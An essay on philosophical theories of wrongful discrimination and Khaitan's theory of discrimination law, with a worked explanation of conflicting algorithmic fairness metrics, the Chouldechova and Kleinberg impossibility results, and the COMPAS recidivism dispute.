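# Theories of wrongful discrimination and what they imply for fairness in algorithms

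## What is discrimination, and when is it called wrongful?

Discrimination, in the broadest sense philosophers use, is disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Most people regard discrimination by race, sex, religion or disability as a serious moral wrong, and legal systems around the world forbid it in areas such as employment, housing and education. Philosophers came to the subject late. Moreau, in *Equality and Discrimination*, suspects that most of them held what the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls the "lay" conception, on which a person discriminates wrongfully when he disadvantages a group out of contempt for its members or a belief in their inferiority. That view leaves little to explain beyond bad motives. But lawmakers and social scientists came to accept that people also discriminate through biases they sincerely disavow, and most jurisdictions extended their laws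 to cover rules that look neutral but exclude some groups more than others.

Software has since added a new kind of case. Employers, lenders and courts use predictive systems to rank people, and computer scientists have proposed several statistical tests of whether such a system is fair. These tests conflict, and choosing among them depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong.

### The generic definition

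Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, an act, rule or decision discriminates against a person if and only if it (1) disadvantages the person (2) because of (3) some trait the person has. In the standard example, an employer who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman. The disadvantage is losing her job, the trait is being a woman, and the employer's dislike of women connects the two.

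Suppose an airline fires a pilot whose eyesight has fallen below the standard for a licence. This case again has all three parts: a lost job, a trait, and a link between them. Yet hardly anyone would say the airline did wrong. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't settle whether an act is wrongful. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, likewise holds that discrimination in the generic sense is not wrongful, although many acts that differentiate between people as members of different social groups are.

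Some writers don't use "discrimination" as a neutral term. Thomsen (2011), in *But some groups are more equal than others*, reserves it for wrongful cases. The paper imagines a host who invites his four male friends to dinner, and none of his female friends, because he feels like a "boys' night". The host selects by sex, but it seems wrong to call this discrimination in the pejorative sense. In earlier work, Lippert-Rasmussen took a middle position, defining discrimination so that it is a good but fallible sign of wrongdoing. The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson objects to mixing the question of what discrimination is with the question of when it is wrong, because a writer who adjusts the definition to fit the cases that feel wrong can bring in moral assumptions without defending them. A neutral definition also lets people agree that a rule discriminates while disagreeing about whether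 it wrongs anyone.

Each part of the definition has its own difficulties. Disadvantage seems to need a comparison. When an employer fires a woman for being a woman, the obvious comparison is with how the employer treats men. But the firing still looks like discrimination if the whole workforce is female, so some philosophers ask instead whether she would have fared better as a man. She may also find a better-paid job the following week. Philosophers handle that case by distinguishing local disadvantage, a setback in one aspect of a life, from global disadvantage, a setback to the life as a whole. Losing the job is a local disadvantage, which is enough to meet the definition.

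"Because of" is harder to interpret, and more depends on how it is read. On one reading, which concerns motives, the trait must be one of the discriminator's reasons. It need not be the only reason or the main one, and he need not feel any hostility. An employer who fires a woman because he wants a full staff and thinks women of her age are likely to be absent after a pregnancy still counts her sex against her. He would do so even if he were mistaken about her sex. The motive reading is hard to apply to implicit bias, where a person's sex or race affects a decision without entering the decision-maker's conscious reasoning.

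On the other reading, the trait has to cause the disadvantage, whatever anyone had in mind. The usual test is whether a woman who was fired would have kept her job if she had not been a woman. This "but for" test easily covers unconscious bias, but it fails in other cases. Suppose the employer fires her for being a woman on the same day that a senior manager was going to fire her for selling trade secrets. She would have lost the job either way, so under this test the employer did not discriminate, although it plainly did.

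The philosopher Lily Hu raises a deeper worry, that the test can be circular. A man fires a woman for refusing his sexual advances. Whether he would have fired her had she been a man depends on whether one imagines him attracted to the male employee as well. To decide what to hold fixed, one must already have decided whether losing a job over someone's sexual attraction counts as losing it because of one's sex, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

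### Direct and indirect discrimination

Courts regularly deal with many cases whose classification depends on whether "because of" is read as motive or as cause. For example, one employer might have a policy of firing women, while another fires everyone under 5 feet 10 inches without ever considering anyone's sex. The average woman is shorter than that, so more women than men lose their jobs under the height policy.

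Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means disadvantaging people by a rule or decision that itself refers to a trait, such as sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means disadvantaging people with a trait more than others by a rule that does not refer to it. The policy of firing women discriminates directly by sex, while the height policy discriminates directly by height and indirectly by sex. The height policy does not discriminate against women on the motive reading of "because of", since nobody's sex was among the employer's reasons. It does on the causal reading, because a woman's sex, through its effect on her height, helps to explain why she is out of work.

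Discrimination is direct when a trait leads to disadvantage through a representation of that trait, and indirect when it does so without one. Intent does not determine which kind it is. A manager with an implicit bias may discriminate directly while sincerely believing that he treats everyone alike. A misogynist who chooses the height rule because he knows it will disadvantage women is discriminating indirectly, even though he does so on purpose.

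Courts have ruled on real height requirements. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an Alabama statute that required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. Rawlinson, who weighed too little, challenged it in a class action, and the Court held that the two minimums breached federal employment law. In Greece, a woman named Maria-Eleni Kalliri contested a rule that every candidate for the police school, male or female, had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. In *Judgment in Case C-409/16* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that such a rule disadvantages far more women than men, so it counts as indirect sex discrimination unless it serves a legitimate objective by appropriate and necessary means. The Court left the Greek courts to decide whether the rule met that test, but it made clear that it had doubts,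 because directing traffic takes no great strength, strength does not depend on reaching a particular height, and the police could test candidates' physical ability instead.

The wording of that ruling relies on an unstated choice between two definitions of "indirect discrimination." Under the European rule, a height minimum with a good enough justification is not indirect discrimination. Some philosophers prefer to call it justified indirect discrimination. If a fire service really does need tall firefighters, both sides would let it keep its height minimum. They disagree only about whether the term "indirect discrimination" should imply that a rule is unjustified.

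A more substantial puzzle is who the victims of indirect discrimination are. The height policy disadvantages women as a group, but a woman of six feet keeps her job under it and a man of 5 feet 6 loses his. Philosophers disagree about whether the policy indirectly discriminates against either of them.

### Which traits count

Treaties and statutes usually identify discrimination by listing the grounds on which it is prohibited. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights names sex, race, colour, language, religion and several other grounds, and ends with "other status". As an earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, such lists do not explain what discrimination is. They also do not explain what the listed grounds have in common.

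Perhaps the traits on which people can be discriminated against need nothing in common. On this unrestricted view, any trait can count, even having been born in a hospital with pink walls. Its defenders sometimes add that a trait counts whenever it is irrelevant to the discriminator's aim. A restaurant owner who wants paying customers, for example, has no more reason to turn away Scorpios than to turn away people of a certain race. But irrelevance is a poor test. An employer who chooses between applicants by tossing a coin uses something irrelevant, yet few would call that discrimination. If an owner's customers are racist, an applicant's race may be highly relevant to profit, but refusing to hire her because of it is still discrimination. Another suggestion is that the trait must be one a person cannot choose or change. This fits race and age, but often not religion or marital status, which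 are also standard grounds.

On two other views, which traits count depends on the society in which the act takes place. Lippert-Rasmussen defends the social salience view, on which the trait must mark out a socially salient group, meaning one where perceived membership shapes how people interact across many areas of life. Eye colour and star signs don't qualify, but sex and race clearly do, because they affect how people fare at work, in shops and with the police. On the group disadvantage view, the trait must mark out a group that is badly off or has often suffered discrimination in the past.

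The two views agree about most familiar cases but differ on advantaged groups. A firm that refuses to hire men counts as discriminating against them on the salience view, because sex structures social life for everyone, but not on the group disadvantage view. Whether the firm wrongs the men is a separate question. The group disadvantage view also seems too broad. People of low intelligence tend to be worse off than others, yet it would be odd to accuse a university of discrimination for selecting by intelligence.

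Thomsen rejects every restriction of this kind. He asks why firing a woman for having three syllables in her first name should be any less serious than firing her for being black or gay. A defender of salience can reasonably reply that the woman with the long name can apply to another firm that doesn't count syllables, while people who lose jobs over race are likely to meet the same treatment again. Thomsen considers the appeal to additional harms and finds it too weak to support a difference in concept. He seems right on that point, since someone could accept the reply and still count the syllable case as discrimination. But the reply does explain why some discrimination is worse and why the moral argument concentrates on a handful of traits.

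### What it is, why it is wrong, and what to forbid

People often confuse three separate questions: what discrimination is, what makes it wrong, and what the law should forbid. An employer who fires someone for being a Sagittarius discriminates in the generic sense and arguably behaves badly, but, as Khaitan notes in *A Theory of Discrimination Law* (2015), he breaks no discrimination law. An employer who requires a college degree of every applicant may be sued for discrimination, even if he only wanted to find capable staff.

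Whether indirect discrimination is really discrimination is a separate question from whether the law should prohibit it. Eidelson denies that it is discrimination. He argues that if any rule that leaves a disadvantaged group further behind counted, a state that merely failed to raise spending on middle schools would be discriminating, and the word would lose its connection with its central cases, which involve animus. Yet he accepts that a legislature may have good reason to prohibit rules with unequal effects, to open up opportunities for subordinated groups. One could equally think that indirect discrimination is wrong but that the state should not intervene.

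The legal question is also unsettled in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, are unconstitutional. The department argued that the guidelines pressed employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal outcomes. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend the underlying statute or end private and state-law claims. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law is right to judge any screening device by whether it measures what the job requires.

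Philosophers build two kinds of theory. A moral theory of discrimination has to fit considered judgments about which acts wrong people. A theory of discrimination law has to explain why the law protects certain traits, binds certain parties and permits certain defences. Khaitan's theory is of the legal kind and holds that the law exists to reduce lasting disadvantage between groups. Lippert-Rasmussen builds a moral theory from a general view about harm and benefit, and where the law departs from that view, he can say that the law is morally mistaken.

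Moreau doubts that the two projects separate cleanly. She argues that a person could work out why breaking a promise is wrong without knowing any contract law, but that decades of legislation have shaped the idea of discrimination, so a moral theory that ignores the law risks misunderstanding its subject. That is a good reason for moral theorists to know the law, but a weaker reason for them to defer to it, since laws can make people's moral ideas worse as well as better.

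An act is *pro tanto* wrong if it is wrong in one respect, which other reasons may outweigh. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is pro tanto wrong, but it is still the right thing to do if keeping the promise means leaving an injured stranger at the roadside. Most theories of discrimination are theories of pro tanto wrongness, so an employer with a weighty enough reason might be justified in using a hiring rule that they call wrongful. Some acts that meet the generic definition of discrimination are not even pro tanto wrong. On most views, the airline's treatment of the pilot is one of them.

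### Answers to the question of wrongness

Theories differ on what makes discrimination wrong when it is wrong. On the harm-based account, discrimination is wrong because, and to the extent that, it makes people worse off, and Lippert-Rasmussen gives extra weight to harms that fall on the badly off. On disrespect accounts, the wrong lies in the discriminator's thinking, typically in a failure to give the victim's interests the weight due to an equal. Those who appeal to social meaning hold that an act can demean people whatever the agent intended, as when a city puts the wheelchair entrances to its public buildings out of sight at the back. Subordination theorists think discrimination is wrong because it helps keep a whole group in a lower standing, with less power and consideration than others. Pluralists such as Moreau think discrimination can be wrong in more than one of these ways and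 that no single feature explains every case.

All of these answers are harder to apply to predictive systems. A hiring model has no attitudes towards women. It scores applicants by the features that went with success in past records, which can lower one group's ranking even if the records never mention the group. Burrows points out that applicants may lose out for reasons that not even the employer can adequately explain. In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination belong to a third category, separate from direct and indirect discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen, surveying accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, concludes that each explains some standard cases of direct discrimination but does less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms. He calls the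 prospects of any single-factor account "bleak", including those in the family he prefers.

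## What do fairness metrics measure, and why do they conflict?

Philosophers usually build a theory of discrimination on cases that nearly everyone agrees are discriminatory, such as apartheid laws. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, point out that there is no comparable agreement about predictive systems. Two people can study the same system's errors and disagree about whether the system is unfair to anyone, often because they rely on different fairness metrics, which divide the same counts of people by different totals.

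### From a score to a decision

A predictive system typically gives each person a risk score, a number that ranks people or estimates their chance of some outcome. A bank might score loan applicants by their chance of defaulting, or failing to repay. To turn these scores into decisions, the bank sets a cut-off, refusing applicants who score above it and lending to the rest.

In this example "positive" means predicted to default, so a positive is bad for the applicant. A true positive (TP) is someone the bank refuses who would have defaulted, and a false positive (FP) is someone it refuses who would have repaid. A false negative (FN) is someone who gets the loan and defaults, and a true negative (TN) is someone who gets the loan and repays it. If the bank lowers its cut-off, it catches more defaulters but also turns away more people who would have repaid.

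Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, with the results below. A real bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but we assume here that we know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Would default, approved (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, approved (TN) | 400 | 760 |

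### The metrics

Five fractions summarise how the bank's system performs in each group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Refusal rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |

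Predictive parity holds when the positive predictive value is the same in each group. The bank meets it, since 80% of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted. Equalised odds holds when the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The bank misses a fifth of the defaulters in each group, so its false negative rates match. But it fails equalised odds because its false positive rates differ: an applicant from group A who would have repaid is four times as likely to be refused as one from group B. The bank also fails demographic parity, which requires equal refusal rates.

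The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly predicts to have it, or FP/(FP + TN). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly defines it as the share of wrong predictions among everyone predicted to have the outcome, which is FP/(FP + TP), or 1 − PPV. In the loan example, that definition gives 20% for both groups instead of 20% and 5%, so the system appears to satisfy equalised odds when it does not.

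Calibration across groups concerns the scores themselves. It holds when, for every score s,

P(outcome | score = s, group A) = P(outcome | score = s, group B).

Calibration compares people with the same score across groups, whereas predictive parity compares everyone above the cut-off. Writers often treat the two as the same, and the encyclopedia entry uses the name "predictive parity" for calibration. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who score above 50%, and every refused applicant scores 90% in one group and 60% in the other. Each score could be perfectly accurate, yet the bank would be right about 90% of its refusals in the first group and 60% in the second.

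The counts in the loan example are compatible with a calibrated score. Suppose the 700 refused applicants all score 80%. Among the approved applicants, all 500 from group A and 50 from group B score 20%, and the other 750 from group B score 4%. If 10 of the 50 and 30 of the 750 default, each score matches the default rate of the applicants who have it, in both groups. The bank can then defend its scores as accurate for everyone, even though its false positives fall mostly on group A.

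### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

Chouldechova uses an identity that follows from the definitions alone to answer whether a better-designed system could satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds. The derivation starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The group contains pN people who have the outcome, and the system catches all but the false negatives, so TP = pN(1 − FNR).
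2. Rearranging PPV = TP/(TP + FP) gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N people who lack the outcome, so FPR = FP/((1 − p)N).

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).**

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. The groups have the same PPV and FNR, so the whole difference comes from the first term, the odds of default, which are four times as high in group A. If two groups differ in p, they must also differ in at least one of the other three quantities.

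The exceptions are cases where a factor is zero. If the bank never refuses anyone who would have repaid, PPV is 100% and both groups' false positive rates are zero, whatever the base rates. A system that catches no defaulters can also have equal rates for both groups, but it would be useless. In all other cases, the bank has to let at least one measure differ between the groups, and Chouldechova sets out three options.

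- It can keep PPV and FNR equal and accept unequal false positive rates, as in the example.
- It can keep PPV equal and bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%. By the identity, group A's false negative rate then rises to 80%. The bank would refuse only 125 people in group A and lend to 400 of its 500 defaulters.
- It can equalise both error rates and let PPV differ. If it raised group B's false positive rate to 20%, it would wrongly refuse 160 people there instead of 40, and only half of its refusals in group B would be correct.

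Chouldechova thinks the third approach may be preferable in at least some cases, and notes that a decision-maker can implement it with a different cut-off for each group. The identity does not settle whether fairness requires any of these metrics, which is a moral question.

Demographic parity can also conflict with equal error rates. A group's refusal rate equals p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, the share of its members whom the bank refuses rightly plus the share whom it refuses wrongly. If both groups had an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%, the bank would still refuse 42.5% of group A and 20% of group B, because more of group A's members default. With equal error rates, the refusal rates can match only if the base rates match or if the bank refuses defaulters and repayers equally often, which would make its decisions no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and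 Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a related result: when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the training data, both overall and within each outcome class, leaves nothing that helps to predict the outcome.

Demographic parity and predictive parity can coexist, but the two groups would then have different false negative rates. The bank could refuse 200 people from each group, of whom 160 in each group would have defaulted. It would then lend to 340 of group A's 500 defaulters and 40 of group B's 200, giving false negative rates of 68% and 20%.

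### The result for risk scores

A bank might hope to escape the conflict by reporting only scores, without a cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, show that it cannot. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among the people in a group who score 30%, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score. This is slightly stronger than calibration across groups, because the score must also be correct as a probability.
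- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

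To see how the proof works in the loan example, let x be the average score of applicants who would repay and y the average score of those who would default. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of defaulters. (If 100 people score 30%, then 30 of them default, and their scores also total 30.) So in group A, 500x + 500y = 500, and in group B, 800x + 200y = 200. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, and the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every applicant who would repay must score zero and every defaulter must score 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the same score, equal to the base rate, which meets all three conditions but doesn't help a lender choose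 between applicants.

The calibrated three-value score described earlier is far from balanced. Among applicants who would repay, the average score is 32% in group A and 8.6% in group B. A calibrated score's average across a whole group equals that group's base rate, so these averages also differ when the base rates differ. A loan officer who estimates risks by hand faces the same limits as a computer because, as Kleinberg and colleagues stress, the limits do not depend on how the scores are produced.

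### How near can a system get?

Exact equality is a strict standard, and few people would call a bank unfair over a gap of half a percentage point. Kleinberg and his co-authors also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which a method can nearly meet the three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. But this can still leave room for useful models, and *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak 2023) shows that many models satisfy several supposedly incompatible metrics at once when small gaps are acceptable.

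How closely a model can satisfy these metrics together depends heavily on its accuracy. If both groups in the loan example have an FNR of 20% and an FPR of 5%, PPV is 94% for group A and 80% for group B. With an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 1%, PPV is 99% and 96%, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 3 even though the base rates are the same. In the empirical findings that *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reviews, near-compliance likewise becomes easier as models improve. The paper also describes a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who combine a calibrated score with equal error rates in the final decisions by imposing the two requirements at different stages.

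The theorems also assume that the outcome has two values, such as default or repayment. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Benger and Ligett, constructs an exception with eight values. Put in terms of loans, each borrower has three payments to make. Members of one group miss each payment with probability 1/2, and members of the other miss each with probability 1/4. The outcome is which payments a borrower misses, but the system predicts only how many. Among borrowers who miss one payment, the missed payment is equally likely to be the first, second or third in either group, so knowing a borrower's group adds nothing to the prediction. Borrowers with the same outcome also always get the same prediction. The multi-valued versions of calibration and equalised odds therefore both hold, even though the groups differ and the prediction is imperfect. The example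 is contrived, and it does not help a court or bank that cares about a yes-or-no outcome.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results grew out of an argument about American criminal courts. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It uses information such as a defendant's criminal record, employment and housing, but not race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged that the tool was biased against black defendants.

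ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 with their later criminal records. It counted scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as predictions of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend by this measure, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk. Its errors therefore tended to disadvantage black defendants and favour white ones.

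Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that these statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates. The company, later renamed equivant, still makes that objection in its *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe argued that the right test was predictive parity and that COMPAS passed it. ProPublica's own figures nearly support this claim, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk went on to reoffend. Other researchers defended the tool, arguing that its scores were calibrated. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy when it upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing (Corbett-Davies 2016).

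Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides could be right about the numbers. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. Moving the cut-off does not remove the imbalance. Some critics thought ProPublica had set it too low, but when the reporters counted only "high" scores, black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Chouldechova calculates that to equalise the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity, Northpointe's tool would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders.

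When base rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates, but a designer can give up predictive parity instead. ProPublica's headline on the new research, *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, is therefore too strong. Green and Hu make a more basic objection, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that treating a clash between statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

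A gap in error rates can hurt people even when it is inevitable. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives everyone rated higher risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were a year in jail and the minimum were no jail time, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about eleven weeks more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. Differences in criminal history account for only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

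*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Chouldechova prepared the data in the same way, so her base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high as well. The mistake also distorts PPV, which is calculated from both people who reoffended and people who did not. It barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

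A harder problem is that the data record only arrests, not all reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives may well have reoffended without being caught. If police catch reoffenders of one race more often than those of another, the measured base rates could differ even where the true rates are the same, and every metric that uses arrests as the outcome could be misleading.

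## What does Khaitan say discrimination law is for?

When base rates differ, a bank cannot satisfy every fairness metric. It needs more than arithmetic to decide which ones are worth keeping, and a theory of what is objectionable about discrimination might help. Khaitan looks for such a theory in the law, starting from the rules that lawyers already call discrimination law. He works out what those rules share, then asks what purpose could justify having them.

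Khaitan (2013), in *Prelude to a Theory of Discrimination Law*, considers the sceptical claim that the rules of discrimination law have nothing in common. There is some evidence for this claim. The rules appear both in constitutions and in ordinary statutes. They bind employers but leave people free to choose whom they date. Some forbid a university or firm to consider race, while others permit it. To find what the rules share, Khaitan compares Canada, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, five English-speaking liberal democracies with common-law systems that have borrowed discrimination law from one another. That makes them a good sample for finding a shared practice, but Khaitan did not use countries with other legal traditions to build the theory.

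### Four conditions

On his account, a legal rule belongs to discrimination law when it meets four conditions.

1. *Personal grounds*: the rule ties what it forbids or requires to an attribute that people have, such as sex, race or religion. A minimum-wage law fails this condition, because it covers workers whatever they are like.
2. *Cognate groups*: the attribute sorts people into at least two groups. Women and men are cognate groups because sex defines both.
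3. *Relative disadvantage*: members of at least one of these groups are significantly more likely than members of a cognate group to suffer serious and lasting disadvantage.
4. *Eccentric distribution*: the rule is likely to bring its direct, tangible benefits to some members of the group it should help, but not to all of them.

The last condition separates discrimination law from other laws that help disadvantaged groups. A statute that pays an allowance to every disabled adult benefits the whole group, whereas a ban on refusing to hire disabled people directly helps only those whom a hostile employer would otherwise have rejected. Other disabled people may gain in time, as attitudes change, but that benefit is remote.

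Khaitan's contrast between a boss who fires someone for being a Sagittarius and an employer who requires a college degree illustrates the conditions. Because the conditions apply to legal rules, the comparison has to be between a possible ban on the first practice and a possible ban on the second.

| Condition | Ban on firing people for their star sign | Ban on unjustified degree requirements that exclude one racial group more than another |
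|---|---|---|
| Personal grounds | Met: star sign | Met: race |
| Cognate groups | Met: twelve signs | Met: several racial groups |
| Relative disadvantage | Not met: no sign is markedly worse off | Met, where one racial group is markedly worse off |
| Eccentric distribution | Met: only people with a hostile boss gain | Met: only people whom the requirement would keep out gain |

The two bans differ in one row. The fired Sagittarius has no case in discrimination law, because Sagittarians as a group do no worse than Capricorns. Yet she may well have been treated more nastily and lost more, and someone who thinks discrimination is about bad motives would expect her to have the better case.

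### Whom the law protects

These conditions determine whether a law is a discrimination law, not whether a legislature should pass it. A ban on rejecting job applicants for lacking a degree would probably meet them, since people without degrees fare worse than graduates in many parts of life, but the ban might still be a bad idea.

Lawyers distinguish a protected ground, such as sex, from a protected group, such as women. Khaitan finds that protected grounds have two features. They divide people into groups with a marked gap in advantage between them, and the traits that define those groups are either morally irrelevant or valuable. Neither feature is enough alone. Blood type is morally irrelevant, but people with type O are no worse off than people with type A. People convicted of fraud do suffer lasting disadvantage at work, but wrongdoing defines their group, and a bank has good reason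 not to hire them as cashiers.

Courts don't usually put the test in these terms. Moreau explains in *Faces of Inequality* that most of them accept a ground if people cannot change the trait at will or if it reflects a fundamental personal choice. Race passes the first test and religion the second. The combination looks odd because it protects people from the consequences of some things they chose as well as some they didn't. Khaitan tries to resolve this by reading both tests as moral ones. On this reading, having a trait one cannot change is "generally not immoral", and making a valuable fundamental choice is good.

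Poverty is an awkward case for this account. Poor people suffer lasting disadvantage in most areas of life, few can stop being poor at will, and being poor isn't immoral. Yet discrimination laws usually leave out socioeconomic status, although the European Convention on Human Rights covers social origin. Khaitan could answer that welfare and tax law deal with poverty better, or that discrimination law falls short of its own purpose by leaving poverty out. The second answer is reasonable, but it turns a description of the law into a proposal for reforming it.

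The law also covers people whom a theory of group disadvantage might seem to leave out. In Britain and the United States, a man can sue an employer who refuses to hire men. Khaitan calls discrimination against disadvantaged groups the paradigm form and discrimination against dominant groups the collateral form, but these labels don't explain why a law concerned with women's disadvantage should help men. One possible explanation is that discrimination against men can also contribute to women's disadvantage. For example, a nursery that refuses to hire men reinforces the idea that childcare is women's work. That argument works for only some male claimants. In *Structural inequality and the protectorate of discrimination law*, Laborde (2024) asks more generally whether dominant groups should get the same protection as dominated ones, and defends a theory based on structural inequality.

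Foran (2022), in *Grounding unlawful discrimination*, denies that a ground has to involve relative group disadvantage. He thinks a trait qualifies if it is generally morally irrelevant and socially salient, meaning that many people regard those who have it as unequal. This also explains why the Sagittarius has no claim, so her case doesn't help us choose between the two theories. A prosperous religious minority that many people despise is a better test. Foran's theory straightforwardly protects its members, while Khaitan's can protect them only by counting contempt or political exclusion as a disadvantage even when the group is rich. That seems reasonable, but it brings the two views closer together.

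### The purpose and the goods behind it

Khaitan concludes that the purpose of discrimination law is to remove relative group disadvantage that is abiding, pervasive and substantial. Abiding disadvantage lasts, so one bad year for a group's employment doesn't count. Pervasive disadvantage extends across many areas of life, such as work, housing, education and politics. Substantial disadvantage is more than slight. This is a claim about what the law is for, so evidence that a particular statute has failed to narrow any gap would not refute it.

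A gap between groups matters, on his view, because of what it does to people's lives. He thinks that everyone needs secure access to four basic goods in order to live well:

- enough to meet their biological needs;
- freedom from unjustified interference by others, which philosophers call negative freedom;
- an adequate range of valuable opportunities;
- self-respect.

Discrimination law bears mainly on the last three. If most landlords in a city reject tenants of one ethnicity, those tenants have fewer places to live, and repeated rejection can damage their self-worth. Access also needs to be secure. A lesbian teacher with a tolerant head teacher may have everything she needs today, but she could lose her job when the head retires.

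Khaitan calls this defence "liberal rather than egalitarian" and, in a section heading, describes the approach as "Comparative but Not Egalitarian". This is surprising for a theory about gaps between groups, but the difference lies in why the gap matters. Suppose we could measure people's access to the basic goods on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 is adequate. Group A stands at 80 and group B at 40. One policy raises B to 65, and another lowers A to 40. Someone who values equality for its own sake must see something good in the second policy, because it closes the gap completely. Khaitan need not, because it gives nobody anything they need for a good life.

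The comparison still matters because relative position affects what people have. An applicant's chance of a job depends on how employers rank her against other applicants, and her self-respect depends partly on how others regard people like her. But suppose that A stands at 95 and B at 75. Both have enough, so the liberal justification seems not to apply, even though the law would still protect a wealthy woman whom an investment bank refused to promote because of her sex. Khaitan can reply that, however much she earns, she lacks secure self-respect while employers treat women as second best. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to distinguish from that of egalitarians who care about equal standing and not about equal shares of money.

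*Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* raises a difficulty for accounts of indirect discrimination that measure disadvantage by group averages, which hide inequality within each group. If striking down a hiring rule moves a job from a poor man to a woman from a rich family, the average gap between men and women narrows, but the worse-off person loses. Khaitan could reply that no single branch of law has to achieve justice on its own, and that he already accepts, in his eccentric distribution condition, that the benefits are spread unevenly. This is a fair defence of having discrimination law alongside other laws, but it doesn't show that narrowing a group gap should take priority when it conflicts with helping the worst-off individuals.

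### From the purpose to a duty

Khaitan distinguishes the purpose of discrimination law from the duties it imposes. In his theory, the law as a whole exists to reduce group disadvantage, while an employer has the narrower duty not to discriminate against the people his decisions affect. An employer can breach that duty by refusing one woman a job, even though this makes no measurable difference to the gap between women and men.

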